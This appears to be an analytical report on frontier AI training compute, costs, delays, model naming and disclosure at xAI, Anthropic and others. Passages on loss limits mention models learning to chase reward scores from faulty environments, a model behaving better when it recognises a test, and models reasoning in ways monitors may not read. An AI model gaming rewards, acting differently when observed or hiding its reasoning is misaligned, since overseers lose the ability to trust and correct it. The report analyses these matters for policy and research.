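xAI trains Grok at two sites, Colossus in Memphis and Colossus II. Colossus opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s. SpaceX states in its stock-market filing that the sites came online in 122 and 91 days respectively and together provide about one gigawatt, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Social media posts often credit Colossus II alone with a gigawatt. The filing is the better source, and by its figures Colossus II was still below that in spring 2026.

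The prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives these results for the AI business.

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Operating loss | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |

Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million is less than 4% of what the AI business spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. None of the figures in the table is a training cost. The AI business includes the social network X, and the computers also answer users' questions.

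An earlier draft of SpaceX's IPO filing put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* uses this figure to argue that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month by renting out computers. But that figure can hardly include the chips. A megawatt can power about 550 chips at 1.8 kilowatts each, and at $40,000 per chip they would cost $22 million.

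### Waiting for buildings, chips and power

Colossus opened at the beginning of September 2024, about 120 days before the end of December, Musk's target for Grok 3. A 100-day pretraining run would have left 20 days for post-training and testing, even if nothing broke. On a schedule that tight, each week of delay in construction delays the release by a week.

The 91 days for Colossus II also cover only part of the wait, because a site can come online long before it reaches full capacity. Particle.news' *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5* reports a schedule with a first phase in July or August 2025 and about a gigawatt by January 2026. On that schedule, a developer that wanted the whole site for one run would have waited about five months after it came online.

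SpaceX has said that its next expansion of Colossus II will add at least 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and more than 400 megawatts. Suppose xAI plans a 100-day run on all 220,000 chips, but only 200 megawatts are available for the first 60 days. If it starts immediately on half the chips, it does 30 days' worth of work in those 60 days and finishes on day 130. If it waits for full power, it finishes on day 160. Starting early is better here, provided the software can handle a cluster that doubles in size during the run.

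xAI shortened the wait for electricity by generating its own. Epoch AI believes that mobile gas turbines supplied most of Colossus's power while Grok 4 trained. SpaceX's prospectus explains why the grid is a problem, since American electricity generation has grown by less than 3% a year since 2023 while demand from data centres has grown much faster. Turbines bring difficulties of their own, and The Decoder expects SpaceX's spending on them to lead to more conflicts over data centres.

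A shortage of chips can hold back even a well-funded company. Fortune reported that xAI got a head start in 2024 by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla. Two years later, SpaceX still had no long-term chip supply contracts and warned investors that its hardware plans could slip, according to Particle.news's summary of the filing.

A shortage of computers is a weak explanation for Grok 5's delay in 2026, however, because SpaceX chose to rent out chips it could have used to train the model. In May it agreed to rent capacity at both sites to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. Willison (2026) quotes the filing's description of the deal, which also mentions that Grok 5 is "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". The agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice. SpaceX may simply have preferred the money,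 since one month's rent would pay for two and a half runs the size of Grok 4.

### Seven models in training

On 8 April 2026 Musk posted that Colossus II was training seven models at once, and added, "Some catching up to do." Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* reproduces his list of the models, which names Imagine V2 and identifies the other six only by size: two with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion.

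By early December, customers had the 1.5-trillion-parameter model, released as Grok 4.5, but neither of the two largest. A May roadmap described in MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026) also included Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion parameters. Grok 4.4 does not seem to have replaced the existing model, because the version of Grok running on X still had half a trillion parameters at the end of June. Grok 4.8's 2.5 trillion parameters do not match any model on the April list, so xAI evidently changed its plans.

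Musk has not said which model will be named Grok 5, as 新智元 points out. In November 2025 he described it as having 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4. The May roadmap listed it at 10 trillion, and CometAPI's summary in August gave about 6 trillion again. A statement that Grok 5 is delayed may therefore refer to a different model from the one he first promised.

Compute is also hard to estimate from the sizes, because xAI has not published how many parameters each model uses per token. Kimi K3 uses about 4% of its parameters for each token, and Llama 4 Behemoth was to use about 14%. A 6-trillion-parameter model would use roughly 220 billion parameters per token at Kimi K3's rate and 860 billion at Behemoth's, so training it on the same data would take about four times as much compute at the higher rate.

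### Why smaller models reduce the risk of the largest

If all of xAI's models use the same share of their parameters per token, and xAI increases training data in proportion to model size, then compute grows with the square of model size, by C = 6ND.

| Total parameters | Compute, as a share of the largest run |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1% |
| 1.5 trillion | 2% |
| 2.5 trillion | 6% |
| 6 trillion | 36% |
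| 10 trillion | 100% |

The four smallest language models on the April list would together take less than 7% of the compute of the largest. xAI could use them to compare two designs at each of two sizes and to test its software on real runs. If a design fault first appears at 1.5 trillion parameters, the failed run would take about a fiftieth of the compute of the same failed run at 10 trillion.

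Training smaller models first also improves the forecasts for the largest. To predict the loss of the 10-trillion-parameter model, a scaling law fitted to models of up to half a trillion parameters has to extrapolate to 400 times as much compute. Adding a 2.5-trillion-parameter model to the fit reduces that to 16 times. Grok 4.8 was also a trial of the new C++ software, so problems with the software delayed a much smaller model than the 10-trillion-parameter one. The smaller models also bring in revenue, and xAI can keep selling them if the largest disappoints.

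Training all the sizes at once gives up part of this advantage. The 6- and 10-trillion-parameter runs had already begun in April, before Musk announced that the 1.5-trillion one had finished. xAI could apply what it learned from the smaller run only by changing the large runs midway or restarting them, which it may have done. Musk had said that Grok 5's training would begin in September 2025, and in August 2026 he was still planning to add all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years. A single run begun in September 2025 would have lasted at least 14 months by December 2026, well beyond Epoch AI's nine-month limit. Most likely xAI started later than Musk announced or has trained Grok 5 more than once.

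## Claude 3.5 Opus to Claude Fable: dropped versions and new names

Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 and never released it. The company removed the model from a web page and stopped giving dates, whereas Musk kept setting new dates for Grok 5. Anthropic has since changed the word order of its model names and added two new names, Fable and Mythos, so readers can no longer tell from the names alone which Claude model replaced which.

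### What happened to Claude 3.5 Opus

The Claude 3 models of early 2024 came in three tiers: Haiku was fast and cheap, Sonnet was mid-range and Opus was the best. Anthropic began the next generation with the mid-range model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, and said that 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* notes that 3.5 Haiku did come out that year. Willison (2024), in *Wayback Machine*, compared archived copies of Anthropic's models page. The 8 October copy listed 3.5 Opus as coming "Later this year", but the 22 October copy didn't mention it. An updated version of PromptLayer's *Everything we know* (2024) confirms that 3.5 Opus was still unreleased in July 2026.

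An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a passage Willison quotes, that the removal was a marketing decision to show only available and benchmarked models. But on 22 October the page still listed 3.5 Haiku, which wasn't available either, so the explanation works only if benchmark results were enough to keep a model on the page. In a podcast that November, Dario Amodei said Anthropic still planned to release 3.5 Opus but repeatedly declined to give a timetable.

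One explanation is that the model disappointed. Bloomberg's November 2024 report on the three leading labs described trouble with it. Understanding AI argued that if Anthropic had a much better model, it would have released it at whatever price made it profitable, since OpenAI's new $200-a-month subscription showed that some customers would pay a premium. But the same article made this argument about OpenAI's Orion, which OpenAI released in early 2025 at a very high price and without a dramatic improvement. A few months of silence about a large model is therefore weak evidence, though two years is stronger.

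According to a rumour, Anthropic had kept 3.5 Opus to generate training data for 3.5 Sonnet. The idea was plausible, since Meta later used Behemoth to teach Maverick. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. He dated that training to 9 to 12 months earlier, which fits the model released in June 2024. Anthropic had released a second model called 3.5 Sonnet by the time of the essay, and the denial doesn't clearly cover it. The denial also doesn't cover 3.5 Haiku or any later model.

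3.5 Opus may also have cost too much to serve. Anthropic has not said so, but sales of a later model make it plausible. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus. Willison (2026) reproduces July billing data from Ramp, a corporate credit card issuer. Fable 5 accounted for 8% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic models and Opus 4.8 for 28%. Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 for a time after government directives, which may explain some of the difference. If a clearly better model sold modestly at double the price, a slightly better one would have done worse.

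Disappointing performance and high serving costs are hard to separate, because a gain too small to justify one price may justify a lower one. Amodei came closest to an admission when he wrote that AI companies use some of their chips to train larger models that are not ready, or that "needed more than one try to get right", though he was describing DeepSeek and the American companies in general. Anthropic most likely trained a larger model and judged that its improvement over 3.5 Sonnet did not justify the price.

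### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost

In the same essay, Amodei described 3.5 Sonnet as a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* notes that some reports had suggested billions. Amodei did not say what the cost covered, but he was comparing it with DeepSeek's figure for one training run, so he probably meant the cost of the final run.

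If the cost was $30 million, that would have covered 15 million H100-hours at $2 each. At the speed of the invented run, those hours would provide about 2.2×10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, and Amodei says it beat GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price to customers.

Amodei used the figure to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance fell about fourfold a year, so he expected a model three to four times cheaper than 3.5 Sonnet by January 2025. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of about a factor of two in compute. V3 would therefore have been on trend if it cost an eighth as much as Sonnet, and eight times V3's $5.6 million is $45 million.

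His own dates give a smaller factor. DeepSeek trained V3 about 7 to 10 months after Anthropic trained 3.5 Sonnet, so a fourfold fall in cost per year gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling that and multiplying by $5.6 million gives $25 million to $35 million, which is within "a few $10M's". The argument still holds, but it depends on a guessed rate of progress and on a rival's assessment of V3. Amodei was also defending export controls on chips, which V3's low cost had seemed to undermine.

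### A second 3.5 Sonnet and a new word order

In October 2024 Anthropic released an improved model and called it Claude 3.5 Sonnet again. To tell the two apart, users called the new one 3.6. Anthropic named the next version Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, as if 3.6 had been official. According to PromptLayer, Amodei had said in the November podcast that the fast pace of development made it difficult to name versions.

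With Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic put the tier before the number, so the successor to Claude 3 Opus was Claude Opus 4. This order suits tiers that advance separately, as Anthropic's now do. Ramp's list for July 2026 has ten Claude models with five different numbers, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5. Old versions stay on sale because Anthropic promises at launch to keep each model available for at least a year (*Model Deprecations*).

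On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was available only to invited organisations. Its name included neither a number nor one of the old tier names. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes Fable as a new top tier above Opus. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. There had never been a Fable 4, but Anthropic gave the new tier the number 5 while Opus was still at 4.8. It released Opus 5 on 24 July.

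Fable and Mythos models with the same version number are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

The two can still give different results. When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, the system could refuse it or pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. On the ProgramBench test, the fallback rate was 100%. A published score for Fable 5 may therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

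Anthropic updated both models to 5.1 in August and to 5.2 on 9 November. The 5.2 models generate text up to 30% faster and cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents, down from 3.5 cents with Fable 5.

### Delays for safety

Mythos Preview reached the public late because Anthropic restricted access to the finished model over its hacking ability. Sixty-three days later, ordinary customers got Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Public evidence partly supports Anthropic's stated reason. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear gain in finding them. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that general capability rose about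 8 points in the two months after Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was "primarily" to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). The word "primarily" leaves room for other reasons, but Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reported the delay, but only from Amodei's account.

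Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Better chips and methods make up for part of the delay. If together they improve by a factor of 3.8 a year, the rate implied by the nine-month limit on run length, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 17% more from the same budget. Anthropic could also keep improving its existing base models. By November it was using an internal model well ahead of anything it sold.

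### Anthropic's loss curve and what the names meant

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses on 4 December 2026 in reply to OpenAI's. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the values below. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which uses a different scale from Epoch AI's. For example, Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's version and 162.5 on Epoch AI's.

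| Date | Model | Loss | Anthropic's ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 | |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet ("3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 | |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
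| August 2026 | Internal model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| September 2026 | Internal model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A tier name indicates price and size among models of about the same date, but a newer model from a lower tier can outperform an older one from a higher tier. Opus 5.5 had a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5.1, which belonged to a higher tier and had come out only a month earlier. Version numbers don't match across tiers either. Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 all went through post-training in the same batch.

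The change to version number 5 probably did not mark a new pretraining run. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same loss, so Anthropic may well have built both on one base model. Fable 5's twin, Mythos 5, was still considerably better than Mythos Preview on some tests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports scores on RiemannBench, a test of research mathematics, of 34% for Opus 4.8, 43% for Mythos Preview and 55% for Mythos 5. If the base model was the same, the 12-point gain over Mythos Preview came from post-training.

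Anthropic describes the 5.2 models as upgrades of Fable and Mythos. Fable's index scores support this description for both point releases, rising by 4.7 points from 5 to 5.1 and by 4.8 from 5.1 to 5.2. The two releases were thus almost equally valuable to customers, but they involved very different amounts of progress in pretraining, with the loss falling by only 0.002 in the first and by 0.011 in the second.

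Users have learned more from larger jumps in the version number. In a comment on craigmart's thread *Claude Opus 4.8* on the forum Hacker News, one user counts the .5 releases as major versions, saying that Anthropic skipped numbers to reach them and that Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4.5 were both big improvements. The same user could not confidently tell 4.6 and 4.7 from 4.5 in practice.

### Small runs at the frontier

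Anthropic reached these losses with surprisingly little compute per run. On the same day, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. These include models that advanced the frontier, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also reports. The hypothetical run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $139 million at rental prices, and GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is more than nine times as large. Anthropic's absence from the top of Epoch AI's database may therefore reflect smaller runs as well as missing figures.

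A single run's FLOP count can leave out much of a developer's compute. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data need so much of it. Even so, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. California and New York both use that number in their AI safety laws to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

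### Comparing Anthropic's curve with OpenAI's

Each company tests on its own data and reports loss in its own units, so Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 do not show which model predicts better. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the curves. The difference in units alone could explain the whole gap. If OpenAI reports loss per token, Anthropic reports it per character, and OpenAI's tokens average 3.2 characters, then Astra's loss is 0.238 per character.

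One fair way to compare the shapes of the two series is by the share of each company's total fall completed by a given date, because that share stays the same if the unit changes by a constant factor. Both series run from March 2023 to November 2026. By the end of February 2025, Anthropic had completed 45% of its fall and OpenAI 24%, counting GPT-4.5. By April 2026, the shares were 83% and 43%. Anthropic improved more steadily, while OpenAI made most of its progress in the last few months. The different test texts could still distort the comparison, since OpenAI's is all code.

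Most of the sharp downturn that 机器之心 sees in Anthropic's curve in 2026 is the single step to Mythos Preview. The loss fell by 0.025 a year from 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's internal models are better evidence of a speed-up. Their loss fell by 0.013 between August and November, or about 0.05 a year, though that rate is based on three data points. The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which suggests a lag of about three months between a base model and its release.

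### Kaplan's three objections to a limit on loss

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to train models below certain loss levels until they could understand and monitor them better. Kaplan values loss as a research tool and an early warning, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan uses GPT-4o and o3 as one example. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. A loss limit set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The scores of the three Sonnet models in the table likewise rise by 10.5 points while their loss stays constant. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

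A limit would also give developers a reason to make loss look worse, and little reason not to, because no customer pays for low loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training goals or let the test text drift away from the training data. If a developer trains a model to put 5% of its probability on a token that never occurs, every true token gets 95% of the probability it would have had, and the loss rises by 0.051. That is more than the difference in loss between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The developer can block that token when customers use the model, without making the model any worse for them.

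An auditor would catch a change that crude, but subtler ones could pass as ordinary design choices. A lower score on a capability index is harder to fake, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that loss can be gamed. They still think limiting it would be good, but less so than other ways of slowing development.

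Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. He also gives misalignment scores (lower is better) from automated tests of the four models that went through post-training together.

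| Model, from smallest base to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The shared post-training makes this a better comparison than most, but it covers only four models. As Kaplan acknowledges, Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

A serious counterargument is that models with lower loss are harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too, which is plausible, but a stronger monitor still can't read reasoning that a model never wrote down.

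Kaplan would combine loss with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica also wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the work of developing new models.

### Capability growth at fixed loss

Ivanov's study of open models also indicates that progress would slow but continue if loss stopped falling. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose at 52% of the rate of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The formula behind this estimate fits the 19 models well (R² = 0.90).

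Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could slow progress by about half at most, with the best open models gaining about 14 points over two years instead of 27. He doubts that the estimate applies reliably to the leading closed models, especially under a cap, because developers would then put more effort into everything except pretraining. Restricting the sample to a single developer changes the estimate noticeably, though it stays within the error bars.

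Kaplan's examples show faster growth at fixed loss. The Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months, or about 16 a year, and OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or 24 a year. But Kaplan chose these cases to make his point, and both cover the period when developers first trained models to reason at length. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out that one-time gain, and it would also leave out the gain from any equally large post-training advance that developers made under a cap.

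## How costs, delays and shortfalls become known to outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their loss curves during an argument over how to regulate the industry. Most evidence about training runs likewise becomes public because somebody has a reason to release it. The table compares the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who gains if people believe it | What it usually omits |
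|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reports and run logs | Chips, hours, tokens, interruptions | The developer, which looks skilled or thrifty | Experiments, staff, failed runs |
| Company statements | Plans, dates, reasons for a delay | The developer and its investors | Definitions, and figures that others could check |
| Securities filings | Total spending and future commitments | A company selling shares | The cost of any one model |
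| Leaks to the press | Missed internal targets, disappointment | Depends on the source, who may want a project stopped or defended | Loss figures, forecasts, the source's name |
| Outside estimates | Comparable figures for many models | The estimator, and anyone whose argument needs a number | Experiments and anything else that leaves no public trace |

Technical reports have the most detail, but developers mostly write them about runs that worked. Meta published a long paper on Llama 3, but Stanford HAI notes that the company did not publish a technical report on Llama 4.

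A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Musk had little to gain by conceding that Grok 4.8 was worse than Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei's figure of "a few $10M's" for training Claude 3.5 Sonnet supported his argument that DeepSeek's low cost was unremarkable, so the figure needs more checking.

Leaks can reveal a disappointment when the developer could otherwise still hide it, as they did with Orion. Later events sometimes show whether the leaks were accurate. Leaks suggested that Meta would not release Behemoth, and it never did. But Muse Spark, which was probably Avocado, came out earlier than leaks had suggested.

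### What company accounts reveal

Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes it more reliable than a blog post. A company can also appear in other companies' filings before it publishes any of its own. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings with the American securities regulator that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. None was a public filing by Anthropic, though it had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The public learned from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for the Colossus computers, according to Hill's *SpaceX IPO filing puts Anthropic’s Colossus bill at $15 billion a year*.

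Details of Anthropic's own prospectus followed in the autumn, and published accounts differed on its largest number. Almazora (2026) reports a compute bill of $518 billion in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. They may be counting different contracts. A commitment is a promise to pay in future, so none of these figures shows what Anthropic has spent on training.

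Reported losses can mislead too. Mowshowitz explains that an $80 billion loss came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's shares rose in value. Cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

Even an accurate total of a company's compute spending doesn't show what any one model cost. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and that spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, Epoch AI reports. These sums also pay for experiments and for answering customers' requests. The research totals of MiniMax and Z.ai didn't show the cost of any one model either.

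### Why a delay needs a stated date

The public often doesn't know the planned date of a run or release, so it can't tell whether there was a delay. Outsiders know that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January because Amodei gave both months. If he had said nothing, they would have seen a release some time in 2027 without knowing it was late.

Developers that announce dates, as Musk does, look less punctual than those that don't, so a ranking of developers by lateness would largely measure how much each one tells the public.

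When a company has publicly committed to releasing documents, outsiders can hold it to account for releasing them late. Google had made such a commitment, so British lawmakers could question the company over its long delay in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI.

### Why abandoned runs rarely appear in cost figures

Most cost figures are worked out backwards from a released model to the run that produced it, so they leave out abandoned runs. If a developer abandons a run after spending $100 million, then trains the model it releases for $50 million, the model's technical report will give the cost as $50 million, although the project cost at least $150 million. The company's accounts include the full $150 million, but combined with all its other spending.

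Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found only two that gave the cost of building their main model. IBM put its Granite 3 8B at $10 million:

- $4 million for processing data
- $2 million for searching for good training settings
- $2 million for the final pretraining run
- $2 million for post-training and the experiments for it

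Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave a total of $7 million to $8 million, with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. Compute was about four-fifths of Writer's total, while the final pretraining run was a fifth of IBM's. Neither company lists failed runs separately, so readers can't tell whether there were none or their cost is part of another item. Both totals are tiny by frontier standards, and the proportions may be quite different for a model that costs a hundred times as much.

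### How outsiders estimate compute

An outsider who knows the hardware can calculate

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek published enough to do the calculation in two ways. It trained on 2,048 chips for about 54 days, or 4.67 million seconds. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 40%, the hardware method gives

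2,048 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 4.67×10^6 ≈ 3.8×10^24 FLOP

Counting operations with C = 6ND gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, so the hardware estimate is about 16% too high. Epoch AI's database guide, *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30% to 50%, which would give a hardware estimate between 2.9×10^24 and 4.8×10^24 FLOP.

For most leading models, outsiders do not know the number of parameters and training tokens, or how many chips were used and for how many days. Epoch can instead estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score. It combines the estimates from many benchmarks.

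This method assumes the developer is about as efficient as the others. If the developer needs only half as much compute for the same score, the estimate will be twice the true figure. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests such errors could be large, since some of those models were among the best available. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates are already based on that relationship.

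Outsiders can also estimate computing capacity from data centres. Epoch AI tracks these through satellite images and permits, and estimates that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s. Companies sometimes disclose their power figures, and Epoch AI converted OpenAI's total into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

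Outsiders can tell little about the size of any one run from computing capacity. At the speed of the invented run, the New Carlisle site could do 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Anthropic evidently uses most of its computers for other things.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch grades its estimates of training compute by how much it had to assume. An estimate is "confident" if the developer reported everything except utilisation, and its 90% range is a factor of 3 in either direction. If Epoch also doesn't know the arithmetic precision, which can change the estimate by a factor of four, it may lower the grade to "likely", which widens the range to a factor of 10. Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible guesses about hardware and training time are "speculative", with a range of a factor of 31.

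Epoch's guide gives the GPT-4 estimate of 2×10^25 FLOP as an example of a speculative estimate, because the information about the model's hardware and training time is second-hand. The range therefore runs from about 6×10^23 FLOP, one and a half times the compute of OPT-175B, to 6×10^26, which is above Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Many comparisons of later models with GPT-4, including those for GPT-6 Astra, depend on the 2×10^25 figure.

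OpenAI has not published the compute of GPT-4 or GPT-6 Astra, and xAI has not published Grok 4's, so these three estimates have not been checked against the developers' own figures. Epoch's figures for Grok 4 can be checked against each other. Performing 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours would take 5.6×10^14 operations a second per chip, or 56% of peak speed at 16-bit precision. That is above the usual range, but by much less than a factor of three, and some 8-bit arithmetic would explain it.

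A later disclosure corrected a leaked estimate of Anthropic's losses. Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's spending relied on The Information's report of an "optimistic" projection from December 2025, which put that year's loss at $5.2 billion. Anthropic's prospectus, as Almazora reported, showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Part of the gap may exist because the projection left out depreciation, which an operating loss includes. The leaked figure was the right order of magnitude, but the actual loss was at least 50% larger.

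### How disclosure has changed

The transparency index includes nine questions about compute, such as how much the final run used, how long it took and how much energy it needed. Only two of the 13 developers, IBM and Writer, disclosed the compute used for their final run and the compute used including research.

| Developer | Share of the nine compute questions answered adequately |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
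| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute even when its developer scores poorly on disclosure. DeepSeek got no credit for stating its compute, but anyone can calculate V3's from the published parameter and token counts. However, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it. The researchers suggest that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data.

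In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score on all 100 questions was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall comes from a harder test, because only nine questions stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. Better evidence that transparency declined is the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report, which fell from 74% to 30%. Some companies also stopped publishing what they had published before. AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 model.

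Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports this with a different sample. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, whereas in 2020 about half of developers released theirs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld the training data size and run length for several of their most compute-heavy models.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission can also put a model in this class because of its capabilities (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

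Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large runs long in advance, the Commission could in principle hear of a model months before its release, or hear of one that the developer later abandons.

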